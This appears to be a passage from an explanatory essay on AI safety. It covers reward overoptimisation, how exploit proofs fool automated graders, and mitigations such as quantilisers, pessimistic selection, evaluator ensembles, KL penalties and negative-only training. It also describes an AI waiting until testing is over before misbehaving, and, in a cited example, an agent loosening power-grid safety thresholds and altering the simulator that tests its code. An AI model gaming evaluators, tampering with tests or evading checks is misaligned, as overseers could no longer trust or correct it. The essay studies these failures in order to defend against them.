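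A rough calculation shows when a model's critique would help the mathematician. Suppose she catches 70% of exploits alone and always confirms a correct warning. When the model wrongly approves a proof, she accepts its approval 61% of the time and otherwise reads as carefully as before. She then catches 0.39 × 70%, or 27%, of the exploits that the model misses, so the model has to catch at least 59% of all exploits for its critique to help her. If it shares the marking model's faults and catches none, the proportion she catches falls from 70% to 27%. She can avoid this loss by recording her own verdict before she sees the critique, and flagging the proof if either of them finds a fault that turns out to be real.

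## What can be done when enough checks cannot be had?

Some failures would do so much harm that a developer wants them in fewer than one in a million outputs. By the rule of three, certifying that rate requires about three million checks that find no failure, which would take a mathematician reading ten proofs every day more than 800 years.

Even three million clean checks are uninformative if the system behaves differently when somebody checks it. As *Embedded Agency* points out, an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. The developer can make this strategy harder by drawing the checks at random from proofs that the policy wrote for real users, so that nothing distinguishes a test from ordinary use. This works for proofs because they do no harm until someone relies on them, but it comes too late if an agent has already changed the settings of a power grid.

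The checks would be unnecessary if the evaluator's average score were guaranteed to be within ε of the true average for every policy the optimiser could choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that the optimiser's choice would then be at most 2ε worse than the best policy, because the evaluator could overrate the chosen policy by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. If ε were half a mark, the loss would be at most one mark. But a small error on tested examples does not establish this guarantee, because optimisation can lead to policies on which the error is much larger.

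### The argument for catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any objective that people could write down or teach. Their argument has five premises:

1. The objective scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. Designers want such objectives because they can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it.
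2. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the objective contains only limited information about what the designer wants.
3. The agent is capable enough to find the policy with the highest expected score.
4. Most outcomes that a capable agent could produce are far worse than the present. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.
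5. Nobody knows in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to attain, so the objective has to put safe outcomes on top in a vast number of possible situations.

They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold t. The threshold lies between the value of optimising a random objective, which they take to be near zero, and the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. They prove that an objective can keep performance above t only if

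information in the objective (in bits) ≥ D/a

Here a is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two yes/no distributions with probabilities t and b, where b is the average value of optimising the best random objective plus half a standard deviation.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose all outcomes fall at random into L groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The designer cannot predict which group is attainable, so the objective must give a safe outcome the highest score in most groups. Each group takes about D bits, and information about one group does not help with the others, so the total is about L × D. Here a is 1/L.

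With t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective must contain at least four billion bits. A label recording which of two outcomes a person prefers adds at most one bit, so the designer would need at least four billion labels. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be much larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

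The most doubtful assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalisation inside a cluster and none between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that a becomes the probability of attaining any outcome in the cluster. They argue that a would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is hard to accept for a broad cluster such as "the power grid keeps running as it does now". A capable agent could nearly always attain it, so a is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits.

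The proof also assumes that what the designer values is independent of what is attainable. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) makes weaker assumptions and reaches a weaker conclusion. It shows that catastrophic objectives exist in a wide class of models, but says that estimating their probability would require a prior distribution over objectives. Marklund and colleagues can say "virtually any" objective because they assume such a distribution, so their claim is only as credible as that assumption.

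The theorem is also about the limit of extreme optimisation. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) separates the hypothesis that almost any goal would cause human extinction if pursued to the extreme from any estimate of how much optimisation that would take. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the model. Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of frozen models to future work.

They do expect ordinary corrections to help with individual faults. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reducing power cuts. Most cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator that tests its code. A designer who noticed either trick could forbid it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand. Updating the objective as the agent works would avoid the second premise, so the theorem does not cover that case.

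Weaker optimisation avoids the third premise. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any information budget above zero there is an objective that, when optimised by some limited amount, produces a better policy than an uninformed one. The proof does not show how to find that amount.

### Choosing at random from the top 1%

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting optimisation with a quantiliser, which ranks the base policy's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This is an alternative to unrestrained optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

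*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the exact rule for a quantiliser. Each output above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, and outputs tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability. No output is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so the average amount of any harm is at most 1/q times its level under that policy, even if the developer does not know what the harm is. Sriraman and Block's selection rule approximates a quantiliser with a finite sample.

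The table uses the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5 between marks and true quality and one exploit in 100,000 base proofs.

| Fraction q | Largest increase in any harm | Expected quality with noise alone | Chance of choosing an exploit | Expected quality with noise and exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 0.88 | 0.01% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 1.33 | 0.1% | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 1.68 | 1% | 1.64 |
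| 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 1.98 | 10% | 1.49 |

With q = 1%, the chosen proof is 1.33 standard deviations better than average. Best-of-60,000 would choose one 2.14 standard deviations better than average if there were no exploits, but with them its choice is 0.18 worse than average.

The loss is much greater when good outputs are rare, because the cap applies to them too. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the base policy's proofs is sound. With q = 1%, the quantiliser chooses a sound proof at most 1% of the time, whereas best-of-60,000 with a perfect evaluator would find a sound proof 99.8% of the time. Quantilisers are therefore poorly suited to problems that the base policy almost never solves.

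A quantiliser also needs a very safe base policy. To keep the probability of a failure below one in a million with q = 1%, the base policy's failure rate must be below one in 100 million, and certifying that rate by human reading alone takes 300 million clean checks. Quantilising therefore saves checks only when there is other evidence that the base policy is safe. For example, if human engineers cause a certain accident at most once in a billion decisions, a quantiliser choosing among faithful imitations of their decisions would cause it at most once in ten million.

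But a model trained to imitate engineers may also make rare mistakes that no engineer would make. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. The cap also weakens if the system quantilises one step at a time, because ten successive choices at q = 1% can make a particular sequence 100^10 times as common. The developer should therefore apply the rule to whole proofs or plans.

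### Discounting unfamiliar outputs

A quantiliser treats every output in its top fraction alike. Pessimistic selection instead discounts a high score where the evaluator had little data to learn from. The cautious evaluator of Zhu and colleagues does this, but may be impractical for a neural network. Huang and colleagues found a method that needs only the base policy's outputs and their scores. It treats outputs as unfamiliar if the base policy rarely writes them, and sets

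new probability = base probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The developer chooses β, and a larger value means more caution. The cut-off λ then follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, the method works like this:

1. Draw a large batch of outputs from the base policy, score them, and calculate λ from the scores.
2. Draw fresh outputs one at a time, rejecting any that score below λ and accepting the others with a probability proportional to score minus λ.
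3. Return the first accepted output, or a random one if the drawing budget runs out.

An output's advantage grows in proportion to its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In an earlier example, ordinary proofs scored 3, exploits scored 7, and a KL penalty with β = 0.3 let exploits rise from one in 100,000 to 86%. With the same value of β in the formula above, λ is 2.7 and exploits become (7 − 2.7)/0.3, or about 14, times as common. They still make up only 0.014% of the selected proofs. (The two penalties measure change differently, so equal values of β do not mean equal caution.)

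With scores from 0 to 7 and β = 0.3, no proof can become more than about 24 times as common as it was under the base model. By the same argument as for best-of-n, checking about 7,300 base-model proofs and finding no exploits would certify an exploit rate below 1%, compared with 30,000 for best-of-100.

Huang and colleagues also guarantee good performance. They compare their method with any better policy that a developer might have wanted. Let C, the coverage, be the average ratio of that policy's probabilities to the base policy's, taken over the better policy's outputs. C is small when the base policy already writes good outputs fairly often. With a suitable β, the method's shortfall is at most a constant times

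√(C × mean squared error of the scores on base outputs)

They prove that no method using only samples and scores can improve on this by more than a constant factor in every case. Best-of-n can do worse even with an ideal n. If better training divides the mean squared error by 1,000, the limit for pessimistic selection falls 32-fold, but the limit for best-of-n falls only tenfold.

Drawing more outputs does not weaken the guarantee. In the experiments with school mathematics problems where best-of-n eventually lost accuracy, pessimistic selection did not. Past a certain point, it stopped raising the evaluator's score.

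Checks are still necessary, because the guarantee depends on the mean squared error. Even if the mathematician reads 1,000 base proofs and agrees with every mark, 0.3% of the base policy's proofs could be exploits that deserve 0 and receive 7. These would add 0.15 to the mean squared error, and with C = 10 the square root above would be 1.2 marks. The best β also depends on C and the mean squared error, which the developer may not know.

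### Using several evaluators

Disagreement between similar evaluators is another sign that they are scoring unfamiliar kinds of output. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests ensembles of five evaluators and compares three ways of combining their scores. The table applies these three methods to invented scores.

| Proof | Five marks | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
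|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 5, 5, 4, 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Exploit that fools one evaluator | 7, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploit that fools four | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging the evaluators' marks can rank an exploit that fools four of them above a sound proof. Taking the lowest mark is safe as long as at least one evaluator does not overrate the exploit, but it also penalises good proofs that a single evaluator marks too low.

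A gold model with 7 billion parameters served as the ground truth, and in some runs the researchers made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance caused no overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when labels were wrong. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single evaluators with clean labels, and about 75% higher with the wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty.

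All five evaluators learned from the same labels, so the gain required no extra human work. But sharing labels and a pretrained starting model also limits what their disagreement can reveal. The evaluators differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data.

Suppose each of five evaluators overrates a given exploit with probability 10%. If their mistakes were independent, only one exploit in 100,000 would fool all five. But if a fault in their shared labels makes 1% of exploits fool every evaluator, adding more evaluators trained on the same labels cannot bring the rate below 1%. Optimisation then favours exactly those exploits. In the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, adding three other language models as evaluators did not prevent a collapse. A sixth evaluator would be more useful if it were trained on different people's labels, and the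 mathematician should use some of her checks on proofs that all the evaluators score highly.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers more often limit optimisation with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the two had the same effect on true quality, as measured by the gold score. They trained policies with penalties of various sizes, using a policy and an evaluator with 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty made the policy settle sooner, but the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the evaluator's own score, so it widened the gap between apparent and true quality.

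They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm already discouraged each update from moving the policy far from its recent version. That seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

Later evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. In the ensemble experiments, a single evaluator trained with wrong labels needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, and final quality fell considerably. This fits the early-stopping account, since a policy that stays near its starting point avoids the decline but also misses some of the gain. With a cautious ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced quality, so a KL penalty may work best as an addition to a better evaluator. Theoretical work also shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, and Huang and colleagues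 note that a policy trained with one can miss their guarantee whatever the value of β.

A developer with few checks cannot tell exactly where true quality peaks, but the formulas of Gao and colleagues suggest that stopping optimisation too early loses less quality than stopping too late.

| KL divergence when training stops | Share of the best gain, reinforcement learning | Share of the best gain, best-of-n |
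|---|---|---|
| A quarter of its value at the peak | 85% | 75% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Four times its value at the peak | 61% | 0% |

These shares describe average quality. Stopping early does not give the same assurance about very rare failures, which can become many times more common even at a small KL divergence.

The developer can also retrain the evaluator on new labels between rounds of optimisation, as Wolf and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d from each round can be summed. Under those assumptions, k rounds multiply the best possible gain by k. They expected this to hold only up to some maximum k, which fits the slowdown Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds.

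### Training only on detected failures

Some checks take little work because they only detect failure. A counterexample to one lemma shows that a proof is wrong, but failing to find one does not show that the proof is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance for several automatic checks on a 4-billion-parameter model's answers before training.

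| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programs (CodeContests) | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests for programs (TACO) | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Rules for logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model looking for errors in its own mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

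The figures of 100% hold only if the tests are correct, and some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working programs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every accepted answer, including the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues instead penalise rejected answers, making them less likely, and give accepted ones no direct reward. Penalising rejected answers does not determine which answers become more likely in their place, so the method limits the penalty in two ways. The penalty fades once a rejected answer has become much less likely than it was under the original model. It is also proportional to the share of attempts at the problem that were accepted. If four of 16 attempts are accepted, the penalty has a quarter of its full strength, and if none are, the model does not learn from that problem.

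The next table gives the share of CodeContests problems for which at least one of k programs was correct.

| Programs per problem (k) | Before training | Rewarding accepted programs (GRPO) | Training only on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

Training only on failures kept more variety, so a set of 512 attempts was more likely to include a correct program, but ordinary training was much better for a single attempt. The advantage at 512 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct program, which takes a reliable test or more human checks. The method also depends on catching failures. On OlympiadBench, where the larger of the two models tested rejected only 8.8% of its wrong answers, ordinary training did slightly better even with 16 attempts.

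With this approach, the mathematician needs to check that rejections are right. If she reads 299 rejected proofs and finds every one wrong, she can conclude that fewer than 1% of rejections are mistaken. To train the model, she does not need to know how many accepted proofs are wrong, but anyone who relies on the model's proofs does.

Undetected exploits can still become more common. Suppose 20% of proofs are sound, 1% are exploits that always pass the check, and the check catches 90% of the remaining failures. If training eliminated every detectable failure and left the other proofs in the same proportions, sound proofs would rise to 69% and exploits to 3.5%. Rewarding all accepted proofs equally could in theory preserve those proportions, but in practice it reinforces whichever accepted proofs turn up in training. On a theorem where exploits are more common than sound proofs, the policy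 may therefore learn to write almost only exploits.
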